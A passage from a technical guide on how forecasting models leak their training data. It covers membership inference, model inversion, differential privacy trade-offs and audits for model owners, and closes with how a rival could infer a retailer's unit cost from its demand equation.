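Doubling a record's distance from the true relationship quadruples the reduction, and doubling the number of records roughly halves it. The weeks easiest to detect are therefore those with unusual inputs and sales far from what those inputs would predict. A clearance week with sales exactly on the line is much harder to detect.

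The best test in this setting still compares the model's error with a threshold, but the threshold differs for each record. An error of 74 units is strong evidence that a week was in the training data only if the outsider knows that a model trained without that week would have an error of about 100.

Deleting the most exposed records from the training data is not a reliable remedy. Dorseuil and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this often exposes other records, which had been less unusual than the deleted ones.

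### When parameters outnumber records

The least-squares formula fails as p approaches n, which can happen unintentionally in forecasting. For example, a regression on two years of weekly sales has 104 records, but it has more than 104 parameters if it includes an indicator for each week of the year and the prices of 60 competing products. Such a model can fit its training data perfectly, so anyone who knows the true sales can identify the training records by their zero errors.

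Tan and colleagues studied a harder case, in which the outsider knows a record's inputs and the model's forecast but not the true outcome. The model's forecast for a member equals the true outcome, including its noise, while its forecasts for non-members stay closer to the average as the model gains parameters. A forecast far from the average therefore suggests that the record is a member. They proved that in linear regression with normally distributed data, the advantage of the best possible test is zero at about two parameters per record and approaches 1 as more are added. In their glucose simulation, with 128 measurements and up to 1,024 parameters, visits also became easier to detect as the model grew.

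Shrinking the coefficients through ridge regression should reduce leakage from an ordinary forecasting regression, which has many more records than parameters, but it can increase leakage when parameters far outnumber records. Farokhi and Kaafar (2020), in *Modelling and Quantifying Membership Information Leakage in Machine Learning*, prove that the average leakage from the parameters themselves falls with more training data and stronger shrinkage. Tan and colleagues examined what can be learned from a single forecast when parameters far outnumber records. They found that stronger shrinkage made training records easier to detect, because it reduced the spread of forecasts for other records more than for training records. The owner of a model with hundreds of inputs and a short history would do better to remove inputs.

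### From single weeks to whole histories

An outsider who holds a participant's full history can combine the evidence from every record. In a small pooled regression, the number of participants limits this.

Suppose a vendor fits the three-coefficient demand equation to the combined records of several shops with equally long histories and similar prices. The vendor's coefficients will be roughly the average of those fitted to each shop separately. A rival who has one shop's history can fit the equation to it and measure how far the resulting coefficients are from the vendor's. The distance tends to be smaller if the vendor used that shop's records, because they moved the average slightly towards the shop's own coefficients.

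If coefficients vary roughly normally between shops and the rival knows by how much, the rival's advantage is about 9 percentage points with 10 shops, 2 points with 50 and 0.5 points with 200. Once a shop's history is long enough to estimate its own coefficients well, extra weeks hardly help the rival. With a forest that has small leaves, extra weeks can keep helping, because each one may have its own leaf.

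### Tests on medical forecasts

Most of the experiments on forecasting models use neural networks. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models* (Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues, 2024) tests attacks on six models that forecast brain activity (EEG) or heart activity (ECG). The attacker already held some of the training data and some data from outside it, and used both to train a classifier to tell whether a record was used in training. The classifier could use the size of the forecast error, as well as differences between the forecast and the true readings in their trend and repeating patterns.

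One of the models, DLinear, is close to a simple forecasting model because it is linear and has about 800 parameters. The AUC in the table is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns, for forecasts five readings ahead, show the best detection rate when the attack wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members.

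| Model | Parameters | AUC, EEG | AUC, ECG | Members detected, EEG | Members detected, ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 800 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 7% | 3% |
| TCN | 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 43% | 2% |
| LSTM | 34,000 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 44% | 4% |
| NFT | 130,000 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 42% | 3% |
| TimesNet | 160,000 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 8% | 36% |
| PatchTST | 3,000,000 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 63% | 99% |

The linear model, DLinear, leaked little, which fits the least-squares calculation. When the attack used only the squared error, it detected 3% of DLinear's EEG members and 1% of its ECG members, compared with 1% for guessing. But the number of parameters alone doesn't reliably predict how much a model leaks. TCN, a small neural network with about 200 more parameters than DLinear, was among the most exposed models on EEG data.

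These results may overstate what the models leaked. Members and non-members came from different patients, and the EEG data covered only 32 people. The trend and pattern features also included measurements of the true readings, so a classifier could learn to recognise the training patients' brain activity without using the forecasts. Koren and colleagues compared their attack with attacks based on errors or forecasts, but not with a classifier given only the true readings, which would be the right baseline.

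In their master's thesis, *Privacy Risks in Time Series Models*, Johansson and Olsson (2025) reran this type of attack on their own EEG models and found it barely better than guessing. They suggest that the earlier models may have been badly overfitted, although the two studies also scaled their errors differently, which could explain part of the gap between their results.

### Tests on household electricity

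Johansson and colleagues, whose paper developed from this thesis, ran the most thorough test on forecasting models. They attacked an LSTM, a neural network that reads a series step by step, and N-HiTS, a newer network that combines forecasts at several time scales. Both forecast the next 20 readings from the last 100. For each of five runs, they drew 100 people or households at random, trained the model on 20, used 20 to decide when to stop training, kept 20 as non-members and set aside 40 for the attacker.

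The attacker's main tools were 64 imitation models, which researchers usually call shadow models. One of the attacks works as follows:

1. Train the imitation models in the same way as the real one, each on a different random selection of people.
2. For each record, collect the errors of the imitation models that trained on it and of those that did not.
3. Check which of the two groups the real model's error resembles more.
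4. Combine the results for all of a person's records into one score.

This sets a separate cut-off for each record, which the simple threshold test does not do.

The researchers ran each attack in two versions. In the stronger version, the imitation models trained on data from random halves of the 40 people under test (20 members and 20 non-members). In the weaker version, the models trained only on data from the 40 other people. The table shows the best result from any attack at detecting which people were members without wrongly flagging any non-member.

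| Data | Model | Imitation models trained on the people under test | Imitation models trained on other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | N-HiTS | 73% (±20) | 13% (±13) |
| Electricity | LSTM | 38% (±12) | 9% (±5) |
| EEG | N-HiTS | 100% | 42% (±31) |
| EEG | LSTM | 41% (±25) | 19% (±12) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations over the five runs. They are large partly because each run had only 20 members, so one person changes the result by 5 points.

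A test that gave everyone a random score would still rank each member above all 20 non-members with a probability of 1 in 21, so the baseline for these percentages is about 5%. The weaker attacks on the electricity models, at 13% and 9%, are therefore hard to distinguish from luck, especially since each is the best of many attacks tried. The 73% and 100% results are far too high to be luck. Even if a test wrongly flags none of the 20 non-members, its true false positive rate could easily be several percent, and an attacker would have to choose the cut-off without knowing who the non-members were.

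Testing single records would have missed most of this risk. The attack that detected 73% of households detected only about 1% of individual electricity records, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On EEG data, the attacker needed only a small fraction of a person's records to get strong results.

Further tests on N-HiTS and electricity data, using the stronger version, showed what affects the risk:

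- **Forecast horizon.** When the model forecast further ahead, from 5 hours up to 80, single records generally became easier to detect. For whole households, one attack kept improving while two others peaked at about 20 hours. These results come from a single random split of the households.
- **Number of households.** Detection fell, for both records and households, as the number of training households rose from 10 to 20 and then 40.
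- **Differential privacy.** The researchers limited how much any record could change the model in one training step and then added noise. With the most noise, the best attack detected 3.3% of records instead of 7.1%, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The model's average error rose by 19%. The limit alone, without noise, had already reduced detection to 5.7% and raised the error by only 4%.

The differential privacy test covered only single records, so it doesn't show whether the noise would have protected a household whose thousands of records all point the same way. Johansson and colleagues also don't report an epsilon, so an owner can't compare the protection with that of other methods.

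### How far these results apply to simple models

The N-HiTS electricity model's errors, relative to consumption, were about 40% larger on new households than on training households. Theorem 3 uses the standard deviation of the errors, which was about 32% larger on new households for N-HiTS and 12% larger for the LSTM. A ratio of 1.32 gives an advantage of 13 points per record. A least-squares regression would need about one parameter for every four records to show that gap, and the retailer's equation has one for every 52. The 73% result is therefore a poor guide to a small regression, but it could be realistic for a forest with small leaves.

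Neither Koren and colleagues nor Johansson and colleagues tested exponential smoothing, a classical autoregression, a tree or a forest. Yeom and colleagues tested regression and trees, but not on time series or with whole histories. Preen and Smith's large comparison of trees and forests covered only classifiers. The owner of a pooled forecasting regression or forest therefore has to rely on the calculations above and tests of the actual model.

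The assumptions about the attacker also hold in some settings but not others. In all these experiments, the attacker already had the exact records being tested. A rival who has a household's full electricity history would learn only that the household's records were used in training, and nothing new about its consumption. The attacker must also be able to enter past values into the model, which a tool that fills in its own inputs may not allow.

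The stronger version in the electricity tests assumes even more, because its attacker held the data of all 20 training households, mixed with data from 20 others. A realistic rival might hold one shop's history and some public data on the rest of the market. It could train imitation models with and without that shop's data, so its results would probably fall between those of the two versions. Johansson and Olsson add that a real attacker is unlikely to have data from exactly the same source or to know the exact training method, and that a mismatch in either weakens attacks.

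Not knowing the training method is less of an obstacle when the model is simple. There are only a few common ways to fit a regression, and an outsider can try them all. Fitting 64 regressions takes seconds, whereas training 64 neural networks may take days. A simple model is therefore easier to attack, although the attack usually reveals less.

### An audit for the owner

The owner has the training data and can run stronger tests than any outsider.

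1. Write down who could plausibly be in the training data, whose participation is already public and what membership would reveal about the others. If it would reveal nothing, stop here.
2. Choose the unit to protect. This is usually a household, patient or client firm, not a single week.
3. Divide the number of parameters by the number of records, and halve the result for a rough estimate of the average advantage. For a tree, use 1 divided by the leaf size. Then repeat the calculation with the number of participants in place of records, as a deliberately cautious check.
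4. Refit the model several times, leaving out a different group of participants each time. Compare its errors on the people left out with its errors on those included, and put the ratio into Theorem 3. Use the same dates for both groups. Otherwise a change in the market between the training period and the test period will look like a membership leak.
5. List the records with the highest leverage, which most statistics packages can calculate, and check whether they belong to one participant. Refit without that participant and see how much the errors on its history grow.
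6. Run the full attack. Refit the model at least 64 times on random halves of a pool that contains both members and non-members, and score every participant's whole history. If the model is a forest or a large regression, don't skip this step because the average gap is small.
7. Report how many members the attack detects at a low false positive rate, next to the rate expected from luck. With k non-members and no false positives allowed, luck alone detects 1 in k + 1. To show that the false positive rate is below 1%, the owner needs about 300 non-members and no false alarms.
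8. Repeat the attack with only the data that a realistic outsider could have, such as one year of a client's history and imitation models trained on other firms.
9. Train a classifier on the participants' histories without using the model at all. If it separates members from non-members just as well, the difference comes from how the owner selected participants, not from the model.
10. If the model leaks too much, add participants, remove inputs or require several different participants in every leaf. Then run the audit again, because the change may have exposed someone else.

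## Inferring a hidden attribute from a model's output

In model inversion, an outsider has all of a record except one input and uses the model to infer it. The missing input might be whether a product was on promotion or which variant of a gene a patient carries. A membership test, by contrast, starts from a complete record. Inversion often works almost as well on people whose records the owner never used to train the model, so researchers disagree about whether it counts as a leak.

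### How the attack works

Suppose a supplier knows that the retailer charged $4 last week and sold 880 units, but doesn't know whether the retailer ran a promotion. The supplier has the retailer's equation, and knows that its forecasts are typically off by 40 units and that the retailer runs promotions in one week out of five.

1. Fix what is known, which is a price of $4 and sales of 880.
2. Run the model with each possible value of the unknown input. It forecasts 600 units without a promotion and 900 with one.
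3. Score each value by how well the forecast fits the actual sales. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the score is e^(−error² / (2 × 40²)). The error of 280 units without a promotion scores almost zero, and the error of 20 units with one scores 0.88.
4. Multiply each score by how common the value is: 0.8 for no promotion and 0.2 for a promotion.
5. Choose the value with the highest result. Here it is a promotion, with 0.18 against almost zero.

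Step 4 can reverse the answer when the model is less accurate. If the typical error were 150 units and the retailer sold 760, a promotion would fit slightly better, with a score of 0.65 against 0.57 for no promotion. Step 4 changes these scores to 0.13 and 0.45, so the supplier should guess that there was no promotion.

The table shows how often the supplier would be right at a price of $4.

| Typical error of the model | Guess a promotion if sales exceed | Correct guesses |
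|---|---|---|
| 40 units | 757 | Almost 100% |
| 150 units | 854 | 89% |
| 300 units | 1,166 | 81% |
| No model | Never | 80% |

A promotion adds 300 units, so once the typical error reaches 300 units, the model hardly improves on the baseline guess. If the supplier sees the retailer's forecast instead of its sales, it has no error to allow for, and a forecast of 900 reveals the promotion before it starts.

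The outsider can estimate an unknown quantity by dividing its range into bands and trying each one, but with a linear regression, solving the equation is quicker. If the supplier knew about the promotion but not the price, sales of 880 would imply a price of (1,200 + 300 − 880) / 150 = $4.13. A typical error of 40 units in sales produces a price error of 40 / 150, or about 27 cents. If the price normally varies by only 25 cents around its average, this estimate is slightly less accurate than guessing the average, although combining the two reduces the typical error to about 18 cents.

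When several inputs are unknown, the outsider tries every combination and adds up the results for each value of the input they want to infer. The simplest version treats the inputs as unrelated and multiplies their frequencies, which can mislead. For example, if the retailer runs promotions only when the price is $3.50, anyone who knows that the price was $4 can rule out a promotion without using the model.

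### The warfarin study

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues introduced this attack in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (2014) and tested it on a linear regression that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Too little can lead to a stroke and too much to uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, affect the dose, so the regression used them alongside age, height, weight, race and medical history.

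The data came from 21 sites in nine countries. The researchers fitted the regression to 2,644 patients and kept 853 others for testing. Their attacker could query the model and knew its typical error, how common each input value was, and the dose that finally suited the patient. In one version the attacker also knew the patient's age, race, height and weight, and in another the attacker knew every input except the genes. The table shows the best results.

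| Gene | Always guessing the most common variant | Inverting the dose model | A model built to predict the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKORC1 | 36% | 58% | About 63% |
| CYP2C9 | 75% | About 75% | About 75% |

For VKORC1, the attack came within five percentage points of a model the researchers trained on the same data to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, neither method beat the baseline, so using a sensitive input in a model doesn't necessarily expose it.

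The gain of 22 points for VKORC1 probably overstates how much an attacker learned from the dose model. The variants are more common in some ethnic groups than in others, so an attacker who knew a patient's race could have done better than 36% without the model. The study doesn't report how accurate guesses based on race would have been.

The attack was only about three points more accurate on patients in the training data than on other patients. Roughly 19 of the 22 points therefore came from the general relationship between the gene and the dose, which the model learned from the training patients but which holds for everyone.

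### Why differential privacy helps only partly

Fredrikson and colleagues then tested whether differential privacy would stop the attack, using the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the formula that the regression minimises. At an epsilon of 1, the attack on VKORC1 was only five points better than the baseline, and it no longer worked better on the training patients than on others. At an epsilon of 20, the protection had almost disappeared.

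To see what the noise would do to patients, the researchers simulated a 90-day clinical trial. One group started on the standard 10 mg a day, another on a dose from the ordinary regression and a third on a dose from the noisy one. After the first week, the same protocol adjusted everyone's dose. Even so, the noisy regression led to more strokes, bleeding and deaths than the standard dose at an epsilon of 5 or less, with up to 1.26 times the risk. It did better than the standard dose only at an epsilon of 20 or more, where it gave little privacy.

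Part of this harm came from the choice of method. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, used the same patients but added the noise to the finished coefficients of a regression that shrinks them towards zero. The shrinkage limits how much one patient can change the coefficients, so less noise is needed. Their models were almost as accurate as an ordinary regression even at an epsilon of 0.1, and their simulated patients fared better than with the functional mechanism. But the models were also easier to invert, as the results at an epsilon of 0.2 show:

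| | Functional mechanism | Noise added to the coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the dose | 22.57 | 1.82 |
| VKORC1 guesses that were correct | 35% | 45% |

The figures in the last column are for an idealised version that chose its settings by looking at the data, but a version with settings fixed in advance did about as well. More training data had a similar effect. At an epsilon of 0.5, training on 90% of the available data instead of 10% cut the error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's accuracy from 36% to 40%.

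Wu and colleagues argue that this is a general pattern. If the true relationship between gene and dose makes the gene easy to guess, any training method that captures that relationship more accurately makes the attack more effective. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because it protects training records, and all the patients in this test were outside the training data.

### Decision trees

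The algorithm needs only a model's outputs, so it also works on trees. At $4, the retailer's five-leaf tree forecasts 612 units without a promotion and 905 with one, so actual sales of 880 again suggest a promotion.

Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, tested attacks on trees that users had published on BigML. One tree was trained on a survey that asked 553 people about steak, risk-taking and whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on a survey that asked 51,020 people about their marriage and whether they had watched a pornographic film in the past year. After excluding people who hadn't answered the relevant questions, the researchers tested the attacks on 332 people from the first survey and 16,127 from the second. They tried the query-only attack and one that also used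 the number of training records on each path through the tree, which BigML included in downloadable models.

| Method | Infidelity: all guesses correct | Infidelity: "yes" guesses correct | Films: all guesses correct | Films: "yes" guesses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no" | 82.9% | – | 82.0% | – |
| Queries only | 85.8% | 85.7% | 80.0% | 38.8% |
| Queries and record counts | 86.4% | 100% | 80.3% | 100% |

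The attacks achieved little in overall accuracy, and on the film question they did worse than always guessing "no". But when they used the record counts, every "yes" guess was right. These guesses identified about 12 of the 57 people who had admitted cheating and about 20 of the 2,900 who had watched a film. The leak was serious for those few people, but an average over everyone would hide it.

Everyone tested was in these trees' training data. When the researchers trained new trees on half the respondents, "yes" guesses were much less reliable for the other half. The trees therefore leaked information about particular respondents, whereas the warfarin regression mostly revealed a general relationship.

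In a further test on the steak survey, the attack was weakest when the tree split on the sensitive question either first or very late. Putting that question first also gave the most accurate predictions and left the attack only one point above the baseline. This is a single result on one small dataset, so it isn't a reliable design rule.

All these trees were classifiers, but a regression tree's file often contains the same record counts, which would help an outsider with step 4. If the file shows that ten training weeks at about $4 had no promotion and three did, the outsider can use 3 / 13, or 23%, as the frequency of promotions at that price instead of the overall 20%.

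### Is a better guess a leak?

Suppose a stranger uses a published model and a man's warfarin dose to guess which VKORC1 variant he carries. By one standard, publishing the model harmed him if it made the guess more accurate. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict version of this standard in 1977, under which nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it.

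Critics reply that this standard would condemn ordinary research. In their open letter *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021) use the example of Mr. S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who knows he smokes can conclude that his risk is higher. The studies reached that result before he was born, so they can't have violated his privacy. To say otherwise, Bun and colleagues write, is "to define science to be a privacy attack". *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same objection to comparing what an attacker knows before and after a release.

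The letter responded to researchers who had found that they could still accurately predict voters' ethnicity from names and addresses using US census data released with differential privacy. They had concluded that the method might not protect everyone's privacy. The signatories answered that such predictions use a pattern in the population and don't reveal anyone's census response.

Dalenius's standard is also mathematically impossible for a useful release to meet, so it doesn't help an owner choose between releases. Wu and colleagues explain that, for any useful release, some possible background knowledge would let an attacker learn a lot about a person from it. In the warfarin study, the patient's dose was such knowledge.

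If a stranger learns about a patient's genes, it makes no difference to the patient whether the information came from his own record or from a general pattern, as in the smoking example. Refusing to take part in the study wouldn't have prevented this, because the model works almost as well on people who never took part. The critics' argument shows that including his record did him little harm. Before publishing, the owner still has to determine whether releasing the model harms patients in general.

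### Measuring the leak about training records

Yeom and colleagues agree with the critics and measure only what an attack reveals about the training records specifically. They subtract the attack's accuracy on people outside the training data from its accuracy on people in it. By this measure, the warfarin regression leaked about three percentage points on VKORC1, compared with 22 when the attack is measured against the baseline guess.

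They calculated the gap for a yes/no input that is "yes" half the time. Let τ be the amount by which the input changes the forecast, which they call its influence, and let s and d be the typical errors on training data and new data, measured as standard deviations. Their Theorem 5 gives:

accuracy on members − accuracy on others = ½ × [erf(τ / (2√2 × s)) − erf(τ / (2√2 × d))]

The table applies this to the vendor's model from the membership tests, whose forecasts are typically off by 40 units on its training data and 49 on new data. Guessing without the model would be right 50% of the time.

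| Effect of the input on the forecast | Accuracy on members | Accuracy on others | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 55.0% | 54.1% | 0.9 |
| 90 units | 87.0% | 82.1% | 4.9 |
| 300 units | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The gap is largest when the input's effect is about twice the typical error. It is smaller otherwise because a weaker input is hard to infer for everyone and a stronger one is easy. In the last row, the measure shows practically no leak even though the attack is almost always right.

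Their tests on real data partly confirmed this. With the warfarin data, the gap grew as the models overfitted more. With Netflix film ratings, the attack couldn't effectively infer whether a user had rated a particular film. The model had 17,769 inputs, one per film, so most probably had little influence on the forecast.

Another attack uses a membership test to fill in the missing value. It tries the possible values from most to least common and keeps the first one that makes the record look like training data. On the warfarin data, this attack produced a larger gap than the original inversion attack, so an owner who tests only the original attack may underestimate the leak.

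If an attack fills in missing values more accurately for members of the training data than for non-members, an outsider with complete records can use it as a membership test by checking whether its guesses are right. The gap in accuracy therefore can't exceed the advantage of the best possible membership test. Yeom and colleagues prove that differential privacy limits that advantage to e^epsilon − 1, which is 10.5 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.1. At an epsilon of 0.7 or more, the limit is above 100 points, so it provides no guarantee.

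### Small effects that add up over time

Forecasting data often covers the same household or shop for many periods, which helps an outsider infer an attribute that doesn't change. Suppose a model predicts a household's daily electricity use, adding 1 kWh if someone works from home, and its typical error is 4 kWh. If half of all households have someone working from home, one day's reading lets an outsider guess correctly 55% of the time. Averaging 64 days reduces the typical error to 4 / √64 = 0.5 kWh and raises the accuracy to 84%.

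This assumes that the errors are unrelated from day to day. But a household with an old freezer uses more electricity every day than the model predicts, and averaging doesn't remove that difference, so the real accuracy would eventually stop rising. Yeom and colleagues and both Fredrikson studies tested only one record per person, so their results don't show how much a long history would add.

### Why the dispute matters less for a firm

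The secret a business wants to protect may be a general fact. In the retailer's equation, each dollar added to the price reduces sales by 150 units a week. No single week affects this figure much, so revealing it doesn't count as a leak under Yeom and colleagues' measure or under differential privacy for individual weeks. A rival would still want the figure, partly because it can help them estimate the retailer's unit cost.

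Adding enough noise to hide the price response would spoil the forecasts. Making the coefficient uncertain by 75 units per dollar, or half its value, would add a typical error of 75 units whenever the price is a dollar away from its average, while the model's usual error is only 40 units. The owner of a demand model therefore has to compare what a rival knows with the model and without it, a comparison that the critics reject for individuals.

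Both measures can matter in a pooled model. Suppose a vendor's model, trained on 50 retailers, shows an average loss of 150 units per dollar. This figure describes the market, and the vendor may want to keep it from competitors. If one retailer loses 220 units per dollar, the difference of 70 is private to that retailer. To check whether the model reveals it, the vendor can apply Yeom and colleagues' measure with whole retailers, rather than single weeks, as members and non-members.

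### Inferring averages of the training data

A regression can also reveal averages of its training data. When least squares fits an equation with a constant, its errors on the training data add up to zero. Putting the average inputs into the equation therefore gives the exact average of the training sales. If a rival has tracked the retailer's shelf and found an average price of $4.50 with promotions in 20% of weeks, the average is:

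1,200 − 150 × 4.50 + 300 × 0.2 = 585 units a week

Average weekly sales of 585 units come to 91,260 units over the 156 training weeks. The calculation also works in reverse. If the retailer publishes that average and the rival knows the average price, the rival can work out that promotions ran in 20% of weeks. The typical error of 40 units doesn't affect the result, because the errors cancel out, but the averages must cover the same weeks as the training data.

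A decision tree's saved file often stores the average of all its training sales at the first split. One query with every input blank can reveal the same figure if the service accepts blank inputs. Sometimes no attack is needed. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart found that BigML published the distribution of every input in the training data, even for models that users could only query.

There is less evidence for more complex models. Yeom and colleagues cite Ateniese and colleagues, who used the internals of two kinds of model to infer facts about the training data, such as the language spoken in a set of recordings. Those models have many more parameters than a demand equation, and the attacker needed access to the model files.

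### Measuring the risk for a real model

The owner can measure both kinds of leak with the same test.

1. List the inputs that an outsider doesn't know and would want to. Shelf prices don't belong on the list, but next month's promotions might.
2. Divide each input's effect on the forecast by the model's typical error. For a yes/no input that is "yes" half the time, a ratio of 1 lets an outsider guess correctly 69% of the time, a ratio of 2 gives 84% and a ratio of 4 gives 98%. If the outsider sees the forecasts themselves, compare the effect with the rounding instead.
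3. Run the inversion attack on the training records and on new ones. Record how often its most confident guesses are right, as well as its overall accuracy.
4. Build the best possible guess without the model, using everything else the outsider knows, including the actual outcome.
5. Subtract the accuracy of that guess from the attack's accuracy to find out what releasing the model adds. Subtract the accuracy on new records from the accuracy on training records to find out what it reveals about the people or firms in the data.
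6. If the difference between training and new records is large, reduce overfitting or use differential privacy. If only the gain over the guess without the model is large, these measures won't help much. The owner can then remove the sensitive input, if the forecasts are accurate enough without it, or restrict who can use the model.

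## Deciding whether the exposed information is commercially sensitive

An outsider who works out a model's coefficients, or last week's sales, hasn't necessarily learned anything that can hurt the owner. Four questions help to decide:

1. Who would act differently if they knew it?
2. What would that cost the owner?
3. How long does the information stay true?
4. Could the outsider get it more cheaply elsewhere?

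Asking the questions in this order saves work. An owner who can't name anyone in answer to the first question can stop there, and an owner who can name someone needs to know what that party would do before estimating a cost.

### The four tests in the retailer's case

Suppose the retailer now charges $5, pays $2 for each unit and sells 450 units in an ordinary week.

The first test requires naming a particular party and a decision it would change. "The chain across the road would move its promotion to the same week as ours" is specific enough that a business could estimate the financial loss, but "Competitors would love to see this" is too vague.

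The demand equation then gives the cost of the leak. A promotion adds 300 units at $3 profit each, or $900. If the chain's own promotion takes away half of the extra sales, the leak costs the retailer $450 each time, or about $4,500 a year with ten promotions. The unit cost is useful to a competing supplier, which might offer $1.60 to win the retailer's business, but $1.90 if it knows that the retailer now pays $2. On 450 units a week, the extra 30 cents per unit would cost the retailer $135 a week, or about $7,000 a year.

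The third test is how long that loss can last. A promotion date loses its value once the promotion starts, while a unit cost stays accurate until the next supplier contract. Sales figures lose their value within weeks, because newer ones soon outweigh them in a forecast. A price response may hold for years. The owner can check this by fitting the model to each past year separately. If the coefficient was −90 two years ago and is −150 now, a copy of the model made two years ago would mislead anyone using it today.

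Protecting a forecasting model achieves less when a rival can get the same information elsewhere. If a market research firm sells a retailer's weekly sales figures for $2,000 a year, preventing a rival from extracting them from the model costs the rival at most $2,000 a year.

| Information | Who would act on it | Cost to the retailer | How long it lasts | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next month's promotions | A rival planning its own | $450 per promotion | Until the promotion starts | Few |
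| Unit cost of $2 | A competing supplier | $135 a week | Until the next contract | Industry contacts, roughly |
| Loss of 150 units per extra dollar | A rival deciding how far to undercut | Depends on the rival's price cut | Often years | The rival's own sales, roughly |
| Last week's sales | A rival planning its stock | Usually small | A few weeks | Market research, sometimes |
| Higher sales before a public holiday | Nobody | None | Years | Common knowledge |

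The dollar figures are correct only if the leak changes the other party's decision. If the chain would have chosen the same week anyway, the leak cost nothing.

### Working out the retailer's unit cost

The equation doesn't contain the retailer's unit cost, but a rival can infer it from the equation and the shelf price. In a week without a promotion, the retailer sells 1,200 − 150 × price units and earns (price − unit cost) on each:

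profit = (price − unit cost) × (1,200 − 150 × price)

1. Raising the price slightly earns more on every unit sold, but loses the margin on 150 units per extra dollar. At the most profitable price, the two effects cancel out: 1,200 − 150 × price = 150 × (price − unit cost).
2. Solving for the price gives price = (1,200 / 150 + unit cost) / 2, or (8 + unit cost) / 2.
3. Solving for the cost gives unit cost = 2 × price − 8. A price of $5 therefore reveals a unit cost of $2.

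It also follows from the first step that the margin equals sales divided by the price coefficient, here 450 / 150 = $3, so the rival needs only one forecast and one coefficient to calculate it. If the rival's estimate of the coefficient is 10% too high, the inferred cost is $2.27. If it is 10% too low, the inferred cost is $1.67.

The calculation assumes that the retailer chooses its price freely to maximise the weekly profit on this product alone, with a constant cost per unit and no reaction from rivals. It also assumes that the coefficient measures what a price change would do to sales. Many retailers don't price this way:

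| How the retailer sets its price | Price | True unit cost | Inferred unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises profit on this product | $5 | $2.00 | $2 |
| Counts on $1 of profit from other products with each unit sold | $5 | $3.00 | $2 |
| Doubles its unit cost | $5 | $2.50 | $2 |
| Follows the manufacturer's recommended price | $5 | Could be anything | $2 |
| Maximises revenue instead of profit | $4 | Could be anything | $0 |

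The last row shows that the retailer charged $4 in earlier weeks, which would imply that it got the product for free. A rival who sees this should conclude that the retailer wasn't maximising profit on this product in those weeks, and should be wary of the $2 figure too.

Price points make the inferred unit cost less certain. If the retailer uses only multiples of 50 cents, $5 is the best available price for any unit cost from $1.50 to $2.50. Promotions need separate treatment because they raise the constant from 1,200 to 1,500. Applying the promoted-week formula to a price chosen for ordinary weeks would again give a cost of zero.

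The shape of the demand curve affects the implied unit cost less near the middle of the price range. For a product that sells 600 units at $4 and 300 at $6, a straight demand curve implies a unit cost of $2 at a price of $5. If each 1% rise in price cuts sales by a constant percentage, the implied cost is $2.08. At a price of $6, the implied costs are $4 and $2.49 respectively.

A forecasting model can also forecast well with a misleading price coefficient. If the retailer tends to raise prices in busy weeks, strong demand hides part of customers' reaction to the higher price. Suppose a $1 price increase actually reduces sales by 200 units. The margin is then 450 / 200 = $2.25, and the unit cost is $2.75.

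Changes in cost can be easier to infer than the cost itself. If the retailer always expects the same $1 of profit from other products, the inferred cost is $1 too low, but a price rise from $5.00 to $5.25 still correctly implies that the unit cost rose by 50 cents. A supplier to other shops could learn from this that a competing supplier has raised its prices.

### Models that anyone could refit

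Some coefficients have no value to a thief. Take a company that forecasts a region's daily electricity demand, in gigawatt-hours, from data that the grid operator and the weather service publish:

demand = 100 + 1.5 × degrees below 18 °C − 8 × weekend

Anyone can download the same records and fit the same regression by ordinary least squares. If they use the same years of data, they will get exactly the same coefficients, so stealing the file would save them only an afternoon's work.

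An outsider can refit a model from public data only if the outcome is public as well as the inputs. For example, an ice cream maker might forecast sales as 200 + 15 × temperature. The temperatures are public, but only the company has its sales figures, so an outsider can't refit the 15. Another ice cream maker could still get a similar figure from its own sales.

The electricity company's reliance on this forecast may itself be secret. If it buys tomorrow's power according to the model, a trader who knows this can predict how much it will buy. The first test should therefore cover both the coefficients and how the owner uses the forecasts.

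### Substitutes for a stolen model

A company rarely needs to steal a rival's method to forecast its own sales well. Exponential smoothing, which forecasting textbooks explain, beat most entries in the M5 competition.

Competition results are fairly dependable evidence because the major competitions score entries against unpublished data, as Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*. The recent M6 competition used future values of financial assets, which nobody could have known in advance. But competitions give every entrant the same sales history, whereas a rival doesn't have the retailer's. The results therefore show that standard methods can replace a stolen one, though the retailer's data may have no substitute.

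Time-series foundation models are a newer alternative. Developers train these large neural networks on huge collections of series from many fields. Most can forecast a series that was not in their training data without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. A rival can download one, enter its own sales history and get a forecast within minutes. Meyer and colleagues list 22 such models from research published up to January 2026, including Chronos, TimesFM and TiRex.

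Their benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well they would replace the retailer's model, because many of the scores are contaminated, meaning that the training data included the test data or something closely related to it. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 datasets and found that only 6% were absent from all 22 models' training and fine-tuning data. One dataset on Australian electricity demand was training data for some models and a supposedly unseen test for others. In documented cases, such overlap improved test scores by more than 50%.

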